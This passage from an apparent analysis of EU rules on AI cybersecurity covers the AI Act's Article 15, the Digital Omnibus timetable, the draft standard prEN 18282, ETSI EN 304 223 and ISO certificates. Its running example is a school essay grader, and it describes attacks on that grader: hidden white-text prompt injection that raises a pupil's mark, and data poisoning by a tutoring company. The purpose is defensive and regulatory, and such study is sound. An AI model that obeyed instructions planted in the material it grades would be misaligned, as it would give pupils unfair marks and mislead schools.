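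AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure in the law for that product. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus clarifies that including high-risk AI does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose an outside assessment.

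Under the Cyber Resilience Act, these procedures mostly still apply when a product is also a high-risk AI system. The exception is certain products classed as important or critical under that Act, such as firewalls and smartcards. Even if the AI Act would allow internal control for one of these, the manufacturer may have to follow the stricter Cyber Resilience Act procedure for cybersecurity. An essay grader is in neither category.

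For a small company, self-assessment is cheaper and faster than a laboratory evaluation, and the people who built the model know where to look for weaknesses. But they also have a commercial reason to stop looking once the product seems good enough. With no agreed list of attacks, a careless provider could produce a set of documents as complete as an honest provider's. Authorities can examine those documents later, but by then schools may have used the grader for a whole exam season.

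Under Article 43, the Commission can respond to this risk by extending outside assessment to the other listed areas, without asking the legislator to amend the Act. In doing so, it takes into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after it reaches the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. It is less certain how this exception applies to a grader that the seller retrains each summer and delivers as an update. The seller would do well to describe the planned retraining and subsequent security tests in the original documentation.

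### The amended timetable

The high-risk duties, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislator chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the cybersecurity standard is late again.

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which Article 12 applies, so the Cyber Resilience Act route opens nine days after the AI Act's duties begin for the listed uses. The gap will matter to very few companies, but a provider that releases a new grader in the first week of December 2027 should not rely on that route.

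The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. According to the recitals, one unit lawfully sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A seller could therefore launch its grader in November 2027 and continue to sell identical copies without meeting Article 15.

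Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This rule might cover a grading system for state schools but not one for private tutors.

This transitional rule may discourage providers from fixing security weaknesses in older models. A provider that redesigns an older model to resist prompt injection could become subject to the full set of duties, which it could avoid by leaving the weakness alone. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change of design. The GDPR applies either way, so a school that uses an older grader must still secure its pupils' data.

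Article 15 could also become narrower for some regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already provide equivalent or better protection. It may then limit particular AI Act requirements, including those in Article 15, but the Omnibus allows this only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Omnibus has also moved machinery to a separate system, and the Commission will add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

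### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(d) separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities are powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, so the postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect it.

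"Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate", and Article 55(1)(d) does not list any attacks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted under the AI Act, supplies much of the detail in its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs this chapter sets a security goal by specifying the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders such as disloyal employees. The company then chooses measures to meet the goal. An appendix suggests some, including encryption, strict limits on access to model parameters, and independent security reviews, but signatories may use others that achieve the same goal.

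The code is more specific than Article 15(5) about who the attackers are and how to stop them. Its security commitment mainly covers theft of the model and unauthorised access to it, because someone who steals a powerful model could remove its safeguards. Article 15(5) focuses more on people manipulating a system in use. If a seller built its essay grader on a signatory's model, the code would give the seller some assurance that nobody had stolen or secretly altered the model's parameters, but little information about whether white text in an essay could raise a pupil's mark.

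The code also has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate to show that they comply, but the recitals of the Omnibus confirm that codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could create one, but the Commission left the duties on these models out of its 2023 request to the standards organisations. The JRC researchers expect the standards for high-risk systems to work for products built on general-purpose models. The seller of the grader would therefore use those standards once they exist. It would also have to test its own product for hidden instructions, however well the model's developer guarded the parameters.

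## The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity (prEN 18282)

A harmonised standard is the most likely way for providers to get a list of defences for AI models. The candidate is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, which CEN and CENELEC issued as a draft in May 2026. Its stated objective is to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which names data poisoning, evasion and other attacks. The finished standard would create a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

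National standards bodies sell the full draft. The free sample contains only the contents list, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions. It shows which subjects the requirements cover and in what order, but not what a provider must do to meet them.

### Who wrote the draft

A cybersecurity working group in JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, wrote the draft standard. Danish Standards provides the secretariat. According to the German project entry, CEN and CENELEC started the work in October 2024. The work responds to a request that the European Commission revised after the AI Act became law.

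Some of the draft standard's material came from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, Van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the organisation had contributed its AI security framework, the *AI Exchange*, to the standard. A conference biography published by OWASP names him as the framework's creator and as a co-editor in the CEN-CENELEC working group. The framework now runs to 383 pages.

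OWASP's claim of influence is plausible, although OWASP has an interest in making it. CEN and CENELEC adapted their definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard to which OWASP also contributed. A company that cannot yet see the requirements can read the *AI Exchange* for an idea of the defences the drafters had in mind, but it will not learn which ones they made compulsory.

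Drafting took longer than planned. Van der Veer reported that the working group had approved a text, and that the Commission and EU countries began reviewing it on 7 February 2025. In November, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that the group had sent its draft to the Commission for a preview. The public enquiry was due on 27 August 2025, according to the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's draft, but it opened on 7 May 2026, fifteen months after the first review began.

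### The public enquiry and the faster procedure

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If the draft becomes a European Standard, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The enquiry closed in July 2026, and German commenters had until 15 July.

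Normally the drafters then address the comments, and the members hold a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the delayed AI standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would then address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not identify.

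As of early December 2026, CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry on prEN 18282 or said whether the draft will skip the formal vote. The catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The Official Journal does not cite the standard, and the Commission cannot add a reference until CEN and CENELEC have published the standard.

EN 18286, a related standard on the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers, gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps take. Its enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports its approval in June, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision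 appeared in the Official Journal.

That was almost nine months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would gain legal effect around April 2027, about eight months before Article 15 starts to apply to systems such as the essay grader. This may be optimistic, because experts probably find it easier to agree on how a company should organise its quality checks than on how well a model must resist attack. EN 18286 also covers cybersecurity, but as part of the provider's processes, so following it would not show that a particular grader can withstand hidden instructions.

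The main reason for skipping the vote is to save time. Providers need some months to adapt their products and tests, and the legal deadline no longer depends on whether the standards are ready. But the faster procedure could make the first version less clear. For example, if a national body pointed out during the enquiry that two laboratories could read a testing requirement differently, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the ambiguous wording, and providers could rely on it until the next version.

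ETUC reports that some JTC 21 experts had concerns about the boards' decisions and that the committee's chair prepared an implementation plan in response. The Commission can also stop a poor text, since the remaining standards need its positive assessment before publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

Little is known about the comments on the draft. The page where the British public could comment on BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* showed none, and neither did the Lithuanian page for CEN and CENELEC's draft. This is weak evidence that nobody commented, since BSI also accepts comments by email. The contributors' page of OWASP's project credits one person with an "EU AI Act standard review in summer 2026" but gives no details. SFS Finnish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026)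 advertised a webinar on 22 June, about three weeks before the deadline for comments, organised by Danish Standards with other Nordic bodies and covering the draft's content and how to comment.

The lack of public information affects AI standards in general. ETUC notes that all ongoing standards projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026, four months after the enquiry on prEN 18282 closed, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

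### From circumstances to documentation

The main clauses of the draft follow the order in which a provider would do the work. The headings give the steps, and the essay grader shows what each might involve:

1. **Circumstances.** The provider determines the system's operational context, the assets that need protection and the conditions in which the system runs. The seller might note that it retrains the grader each summer on essays marked by teachers at many schools.
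2. **Vulnerabilities.** The provider identifies weaknesses specific to AI. The grader learns from marks that the seller cannot check one by one.
3. **Threats.** The provider identifies what could exploit those weaknesses. A tutoring company might submit essays with inflated marks so that a phrase it teaches its pupils earns extra credit.
4. **Risks.** The provider determines which risks are relevant and which it can accept. The seller would consider how likely such a scheme is and how many marks it could distort.
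5. **Measures.** The provider selects and implements defences.
6. **Testing.** The provider tests resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks. Other headings cover exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team tests, in which people play the part of attackers.
7. **Documentation.** The provider records the results of the earlier steps and writes instructions for use. For the grader, these might tell schools who should be allowed to submit essays for retraining.

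The sequence could help an auditor considerably, because the clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a subclause that links them to measures. The auditor should be able to start from poisoned essays and trace the seller's reasoning to a specific defence and test. A long list of security products unconnected to any identified threat would be easy to spot.

The testing clause also has a subclause on "life cycle triggers". Retraining would be an obvious trigger for new tests, but the heading alone does not show whether the drafters included it. Another subclause covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can greatly affect test results, because someone with a copy of the model can try attacks in private, while a pupil graded by the system may see only the final mark.

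The results of these steps feed into the provider's risk management process for the AI system as a whole. CEN and CENELEC do not intend the steps to form a separate risk management system. This avoids duplicate work, but a poor overall assessment could then lead to poorly chosen security measures.

The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk may cause such a problem. It combines the probability of an incident with the size of the resulting "loss or disruption", and a note refers to harm to an organisation, whereas Article 32 of the GDPR concerns risks to people. If the grader revealed one former pupil's essay about an illness, the seller might lose very little while the pupil suffered serious harm. A provider that read only the definition might overlook the pupil, although a careful one would not, because the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

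### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

The clause on measures divides the work according to the attacks named in Article 15(5) and the five verbs the Act uses for dealing with them. Each combination has its own subclause:

| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1.1 | 10.1.2 | 10.1.3 | 10.1.4 | 10.1.5 |
| Model poisoning | 10.2.1 | 10.2.2 | 10.2.3 | 10.2.4 | 10.2.5 |
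| Adversarial attacks or evasion | 10.3.2 | 10.3.3 | 10.3.4 | 10.3.5 | 10.3.6 |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4.1 | 10.4.2 | 10.4.3 | 10.4.4 | 10.4.5 |
| Model flaws | 10.5.1 | 10.5.2 | 10.5.3 | 10.5.4 | 10.5.5 |

The following examples illustrate how the five verbs in the data poisoning row might apply to the tutoring company's scheme. They are not requirements from the draft.

To prevent poisoning, the seller could accept training essays only from teachers whose identity it has confirmed. To detect it, the seller could search for phrases that are much more common in essays with top marks than in other essays. CEN and CENELEC define detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and note that it can happen during training, deployment or operation. The seller could therefore also watch for a sudden rise in marks at one group of schools once the new model is in use.

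Once it found the phrase, the seller could respond by withdrawing the new model, returning to last year's version and warning the schools. It could resolve the problem by deleting the false essays, retraining the model and marking the affected essays again.

CEN and CENELEC use "control" here for measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time. This is narrower than in most security documents, where the word can mean any safeguard. For example, the seller could limit how many training essays come from any one school, so that a dishonest teacher who passed the identity check could shift the marks only slightly.

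This structure is more specific than Article 15(5). A provider with a filter for suspicious essays but no plan for a poisoned model would see the gap in its own documentation. An auditor could also ask about each combination. Whether two auditors would accept the same answers depends on the requirements in the subclauses.

The definitions also settle some questions that the Act leaves open. CEN and CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. This supports the narrower reading, under which an ordinary marking error is not a model flaw. However, a note adds that model flaws exist independently of external attacks, so CEN and CENELEC may need to clarify whether a weakness counts before anyone has exploited it. Their definition of cybersecurity for AI systems includes attempts to compromise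 a system's "security properties", such as an outsider extracting a pupil's essay without changing how the grader works.

Prompt injection does not have its own row. The draft defines both the direct and the indirect form, and a subclause on threats related to generative AI, including large language models, follows the five attack classes. In the contents list, this subclause starts on page 35 and the testing clause on page 36, so it can fill little more than a page. Its heading has no subdivisions for the five kinds of measure. Hidden instructions may be the most likely attack on the essay grader, so the seller would need to know whether this subclause contains its own requirements or only refers back to the other subclauses.

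### Objective criteria and pass marks

CEN and CENELEC state in the scope that the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. If the finished standard does this, it could be specific and easy for an outsider to check. The German project entry also describes the scope, but leaves out the sentence about objective criteria.

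The testing clause ends with a subclause on acceptance criteria, a term that usually means the test results that count as a pass. A standard could set a limit itself, for example by allowing no more than five out of a thousand hidden instructions to change a mark. It could instead require each provider to choose a limit before testing and explain the choice. An auditor could then check that the provider had set a limit and stayed within it, but one provider might choose 0.5% and another 10%.

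According to the contents list, the subclause takes up less than a page, which would be very short for limits covering every attack and every kind of high-risk system. The list does not show which approach the drafters took.

One limit may not suit all systems, because a rate of successful attacks that is tolerable in a grader whose marks a teacher always reviews could be unacceptable in a medical device. But a standard could set different limits for different levels of harm, or at least require every provider to calculate its failure rate in the same way. Buyers could then compare two graders that the law allows.

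### When a provider may use alternative measures

The introduction sets out four principles for interpreting the draft. Under one of them, a provider can use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify those measures in its technical documentation.

CEN and CENELEC explain that security techniques for AI are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for every type of system. If the seller of the essay grader trained its own model, it could inspect the parameters and training data for signs of tampering. It could not do this if it built the grader on another company's model that it could reach only over the internet. It might instead test the model's behaviour after each update and keep marks provisional until a teacher approved them. A standard that required sellers to inspect the parameters would exclude such products, even if these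 other measures protected pupils equally well.

The flexibility also has risks. The introduction does not define "reasonably attainable", so a seller could argue that a technique is out of reach because it costs too much. The standard could therefore make cost a consideration, although Article 15(5) does not mention it. The principle also requires only a justification, whereas a provider that departs from the Commission's common specifications under Article 41 must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

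The AI Act lets the seller of the grader assess its own product, so the seller would usually decide alone that a technique was unattainable, choose the alternative and declare that the system conformed to the standard. An authority could challenge this later, but the seller would claim a presumption of conformity. It is uncertain how far that presumption would extend to a measure that the standard does not describe.

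The effect of the alternative-measures principle depends largely on the acceptance criteria. Providers can choose their own methods without lowering the level of protection if every alternative has to pass the same demanding tests as the technique it replaces. But if providers can also set the threshold for passing, the principle could turn a specific requirement back into a general duty to take appropriate measures.

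In another principle, CEN and CENELEC accept that some risk will always remain, as the CJEU does for breaches under the GDPR. They say the draft aims for "proportionate" mitigation "in line with the state of the art". Providers that consult the standard to learn what those terms mean will therefore need its requirement clauses to be more exact than its introduction.

### What the draft leaves to other standards

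The draft does not cover conventional security, and CEN and CENELEC expect providers to use it together with other harmonised standards supporting the AI Act. An annex recommends including AI in a company's information security management system, but the annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

This division of work avoids repeating established standards and lets the drafters concentrate on attacks that those standards barely cover. It also limits what a provider can prove by following the draft. The draft has no normative references (other standards that a user must apply to comply with it), so the seller could meet every requirement on poisoned essays and still store its training data behind a weak password. It would need separate evidence of its conventional security, for instance from its work under the Cyber Resilience Act.

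Annex ZA links the clauses of the standard to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. ETUC notes that every candidate harmonised standard must have such an annex. A provider should read the final version before claiming a presumption of conformity, since it will show which parts of Article 15 the drafters meant the standard to address.

The boundary between AI-specific and conventional security will sometimes be hard to draw. The draft defines an AI attack in which hostile code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads the file, but ordinary malware protection might also catch that code. Prompt injection is also an AI attack, but its harm depends partly on the grader's access rights, which are a matter of conventional security. An auditor who examined only the model's resistance to hidden instructions could miss the simplest defence, which is to stop the grader from opening other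 pupils' files.

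## Voluntary baselines: ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO certificates

CEN and CENELEC have not finished prEN 18282, but another European Standard on AI security, ETSI's EN 304 223, has existed since December 2025 and is free to download. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), aims to give everyone in the AI supply chain "clear baseline security requirements". Companies can also obtain certificates under international standards for how they manage information security or AI. Both options are voluntary, and neither gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act.

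### From a British code to a European Standard

The text began as a British policy document. The UK government based it partly on guidelines that its National Cyber Security Centre had published in November 2023, and asked for comments between May and August 2024. Of the respondents, 80% endorsed the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure how acceptable respondents found the principles, not whether the principles stop attacks. The government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, and had planned from the start to use it to help create a global standard at ETSI.

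ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that the specification contained 13 core principles and 72 "trackable principles". Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* explains that ETSI needs a consultation and a ballot among national standards organisations to turn a specification into a European Standard. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

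The wording changed very little from the British code to the European Standard. For example, the rule that AI systems must withstand adversarial attacks is identical in both. However, ETSI added notes on how the roles in the standard relate to those in the AI Act.

### Roles and life-cycle phases

ETSI addresses its provisions mainly to three groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators deploy it within their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians look after the integrity of the data and control who may use it. Two further groups, end-users and affected entities, mostly receive information and protection.

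One organisation can have several roles. The seller of the essay grader is a developer, and also the data custodian for the marked essays it trains on. A school that installs the grader is a system operator, and also the data custodian for the essays its pupils hand in. The school's teachers are end-users. ETSI notes that a developer can be a provider under the AI Act. A system operator can be a deployer, and also a provider if it changes the system.

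Pupils are harder to place in a group. ETSI defines "affected entities", the group whose name seems to fit them, as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. The British code has the same wording, so this looks like an old drafting error. It matters little in practice, because the only provision that mentions affected entities recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

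The 13 principles fall into five phases of a system's life:

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Train staff; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; enable human responsibility | 26 |
| Secure development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | 31 |
| Secure deployment | Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 |
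| Secure maintenance | Provide updates; monitor the system's behaviour | 8 |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly | 2 |

Almost four-fifths of the provisions come under design and development. This emphasis suits data and model poisoning, which usually happen before release, better than prompt injection, where a pupil's hidden instructions reach the grader only once it is in use.

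### Requirements and recommendations

As in other standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only "should". A company can ignore every recommendation and still claim to conform.

Several of the recommendations are among the parts most relevant to attacks on models:

- Developers and system operators must analyse threats, but ETSI only recommends that they include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.
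- They must test their systems, but using independent testers with relevant skills is a recommendation.
- Developers should evaluate whether a model's outputs let someone reverse engineer its training data. Nothing obliges them to.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests.

The last of these affects the essay grader every summer. ETSI requires developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, so the seller could not skip testing the retrained grader. But it could run a much shorter test than it ran for the original.

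### Acts, processes and outcomes

Hall, who works for the government department behind the British code, says the European Standard turns general principles into "clear, testable requirements". Its provisions vary in how testable they are. Some call for an act that an auditor can confirm from a document, a message or a system setting. Others call for a process, such as an assessment or a test, but let the organisation decide how thorough it should be. The rest describe a result without stating how much of it is enough.

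| Kind of provision | Total | With a "shall" | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable act | 34 | 24 | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy; release cryptographic hashes of model components; keep an inventory of assets |
| Process | 29 | 19 | Carry out threat modelling; assess the risks of external components; test before deployment |
| Outcome without a threshold | 9 | 6 | Design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks"; protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |

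These numbers are approximate because some provisions could go in more than one row. For example, the rule that an AI system may have only the permissions it needs counts here as a checkable act, since an auditor can compare a list of permissions with a list of functions, but others might call it an outcome. Moving a few of these provisions would not change the overall pattern.

An auditor can check in a minute whether the seller has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders can report a weakness. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the seller releases hashes for the parts of its model, a school can recalculate them to confirm that it has received the genuine version. The hashes would not help if the model was already poisoned when the seller calculated them.

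ETSI also requires developers who use training data from public sources to document where the data came from and how they obtained and used it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time. If a developer later learns that someone tampered with a website, it can then check whether its model was trained on data from that site. This provision would not cover the essays that teachers mark for the grader, because they are not public data.

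**Processes.** In threat modelling, an organisation works out who might attack its system and how. Two auditors would probably agree on whether the seller had done this, because there would be notes, diagrams or a list of threats, but they might disagree about whether it was thorough. The testing provisions have the same weakness, because they do not prescribe particular attacks, a number of attempts or a pass mark.

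The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks is the most important provision for an AI model and one of the hardest to check. Taken literally, it is impossible to meet, and ETSI acknowledges elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An auditor therefore has to decide which attacks a grader should resist and how often it may fail, but ETSI gives no guidance on either decision.

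Hall's description is therefore about half right. An outsider can check nearly half of the provisions with little room for dispute, which is more than Article 32 of the GDPR or Article 15 of the AI Act offers. But these provisions concern records, communication, plans and settings, and none specifies how a model must respond to an attack.

ETSI EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but in none of its 72 provisions. The closest requirement is to withstand "unexpected inputs", and the closest recommendation is to evaluate whether a model's outputs give users "unintended influence over the system". The limit on permissions is probably the standard's most useful defence against prompt injection, but it would not stop instructions hidden in white text in an essay from raising the essay's mark.

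### Cost and "corporate risk tolerance"

Even a required control may depend on the organisation's own preferences. System operators must address the risks they find based on several factors, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". They should also monitor their infrastructure according to their "risk appetite".

Article 32 of the GDPR also includes cost as a factor, but risk tolerance is different because each organisation sets its own. Suppose the seller tells two schools that it cannot fully prevent hidden instructions from changing marks. One school has a teacher review every essay. The other accepts a few wrong marks, so it tells its teachers about the problem, as ETSI requires, and does nothing more. Both schools could claim to conform, although the relevant risk under the GDPR is the risk to the pupils.

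Some flexibility makes sense because ETSI wrote the standard for organisations of any size and for very different kinds of AI systems. But if each organisation decides the matter according to its own risk tolerance, the result is difficult to call a minimum.

### The guide to implementation

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) explains how an organisation might meet each provision. It grew out of a guide for the British code. According to the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government commissioned that guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

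For each provision, the guide describes the threats it addresses and suggests measures for several imaginary organisations, including a company with a chatbot, a firm that detects fraud, a large provider of language models and a small organisation that releases its model openly. The chatbot example is closest to the essay grader, because the company builds its product on someone else's language model.

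ETSI's suggestions are often practical. Its advice on permissions is that the chatbot company consider what would happen if the chatbot used its connections to other systems in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. The company might also show a security specialist the full list of connections and ask what harm they could cause. The seller of the grader could carry out the same review in an afternoon.

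The guide recommends threat modelling, standard security controls and a test case for each control to help systems withstand attacks. For the chatbot, it also recommends checking inputs to prevent prompt injection. This advice is sensible, but it sets out a process instead of defining the required outcome, so an organisation still has to decide what counts as a pass. The guide is similarly open about "regularly", which can mean anything from continuous checks to one a year, depending on the risks and the needs of the system.

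The examples are not binding. ETSI states that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways, and that the guide does not cover how to verify conformity.

### Whether anyone certifies against the standard

A separate document, TS 104 216, covers verification. ETSI refers to it in the standard as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions. It could settle much of what the standard leaves open, for instance by listing the evidence an assessor should ask for under each provision. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a note from the British technology trade association techUK, described it in January as still in development. ETSI does not appear to have published it by early December.

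No certification body appears to offer a certificate against EN 304 223, although there is a market for assessing AI. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI now offers independent tests of adapted language models for quality, safety and fitness for purpose; conformity assessments for high-risk biometric systems under the AI Act; and a certification for AI agents that includes security testing. BSI does not present any of these as certification against the ETSI standard.

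For now, a company that claims to conform has usually assessed itself. ETSI requires developers and system operators to carry out due diligence on external providers, and recommends making sure that those providers follow the standard. The guide suggests asking for evidence. If a supplier has none, a small organisation can read the supplier's documentation, judge whether the supplier follows the standard, and record its findings on a wiki page. This is better than not checking, but much weaker than an independent evaluation.

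ETSI (2026) also announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Its announced subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and confidentiality. Of these, only confidentiality is clearly about attacks on a model.

### A European Standard without an EU law behind it

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that does not make it a harmonised standard. It has no reference in the Official Journal under the AI Act.

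National catalogues link the draft prEN 18282 more closely to the AI Act than the published EN 304 223. The Estonian entry for the latter, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* names the AI Act in the equivalent field, but marks the draft as "Not Harmonized". ETSI mentions the Act in EN 304 223 only to explain the roles, and includes no annex linking the standard's provisions to the Act's requirements.

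The Commission could in theory cite EN 304 223 later, but the present text would be a poor candidate. The JRC researchers expect harmonised standards to contain requirements precise enough to verify, and a duty to withstand attacks is too vague for that.

The standard can still matter in a dispute under the GDPR, where the controller must prove that its security was appropriate. If an outsider extracted a former pupil's essay from the grader, the seller could show that it had followed a published European Standard, and the court would decide how much weight to give that. A seller that had ignored even the simple requirements, such as having a plan for AI incidents, might struggle to explain why, since the standard was free.

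Contracts can also make the standard binding. Hall suggests that organisations refer to it in their requirements for suppliers. A city that bought the grader for all its schools could require the seller to comply with EN 304 223. The seller would then have to follow the standard under the contract, though not under the AI Act. The city would be wise to specify which of the standard's recommendations are compulsory and which security tests the grader must pass.

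### What ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates attest

Certification is widely available under two international standards for management systems. One of them, ISO/IEC 27001, covers information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to its information, chooses controls and keeps checking whether they work. An auditor then examines whether the company runs this system in practice. If the seller of the grader held a certificate, it would be useful evidence that the seller controls access to the grader's training data and model files only if the system included them, and not just the seller's customer database, for example.

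ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. According to BSI (2025), organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services can apply it. The slides of BSI (2026) present its main clauses as a cycle in which an organisation plans by examining its context, leadership and risks, carries out its plans, evaluates the results and makes improvements. The standard also covers matters that ISO/IEC 27001 was not written for, such as where training data come from, how the organisation prepares them, and how an AI system may affect people. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in presenting the standard as useful, but these subjects are clearly relevant to AI security. For example, a seller that records the origin of every essay has a better chance of tracing poisoned ones.

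Neither standard sets a level of resistance to attack. The organisation defines its own objectives and decides which risks it can accept, and the auditor checks that the organisation follows its own system.

*Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a typical case. Suprema sells devices that check people's faces or other biometric features before opening a door. In July 2026 it announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the AI used in several of its product lines. The auditor examined its policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight. Lagonsin notes that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well an individual product performs. Because the certificate's scope names products, a buyer could easily assume that their performance had been assessed too. A bank that wanted to know how often a printed photograph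 could fool one of the devices would have to ask for test results.

The rules for auditors reflect the same distinction. *Pilot accreditation update*, from the British national accreditation body UKAS, describes accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which is for bodies that certify management systems rather than products. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) says the standard is meant to make such audits more consistent. The standard may give buyers more confidence in the auditors, but the audits still assess an organisation and do not test a model.

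ISO certificates have limited legal effect. Unlike EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A company can still use an ISO certificate as ordinary evidence of its security under the GDPR.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on security threats specific to AI systems. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could use it to extend its risk assessment beyond threats such as stolen passwords to include poisoned training data and model extraction.

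Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it contains no requirements for an auditor to certify against, and a seller's claim to be "ISO/IEC 27090 certified" would be misleading. It is more useful for a buyer to ask whether the seller's risk assessment covers the threats in the document and what the seller did about each one.

### Certificates for models that keep changing

When a model changes often, a management-system certificate can stay accurate for longer than a product certificate, because the seller's procedures for vetting essays and testing new versions can stay the same from year to year. A product certificate for last summer's model may no longer describe the one in use. Zorz (2026) writes in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that certification shows a buyer what was evaluated, in which version and configuration, but not whether the product is secure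 today.

When it announced another specification, TS 104 008, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. For the essay grader, this might mean running the same set of hostile essays against every new version and alerting an assessor if more of them succeed than before. Someone would first have to decide which essays to include and how many may succeed.

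## How far resistance to attack can be tested and certified

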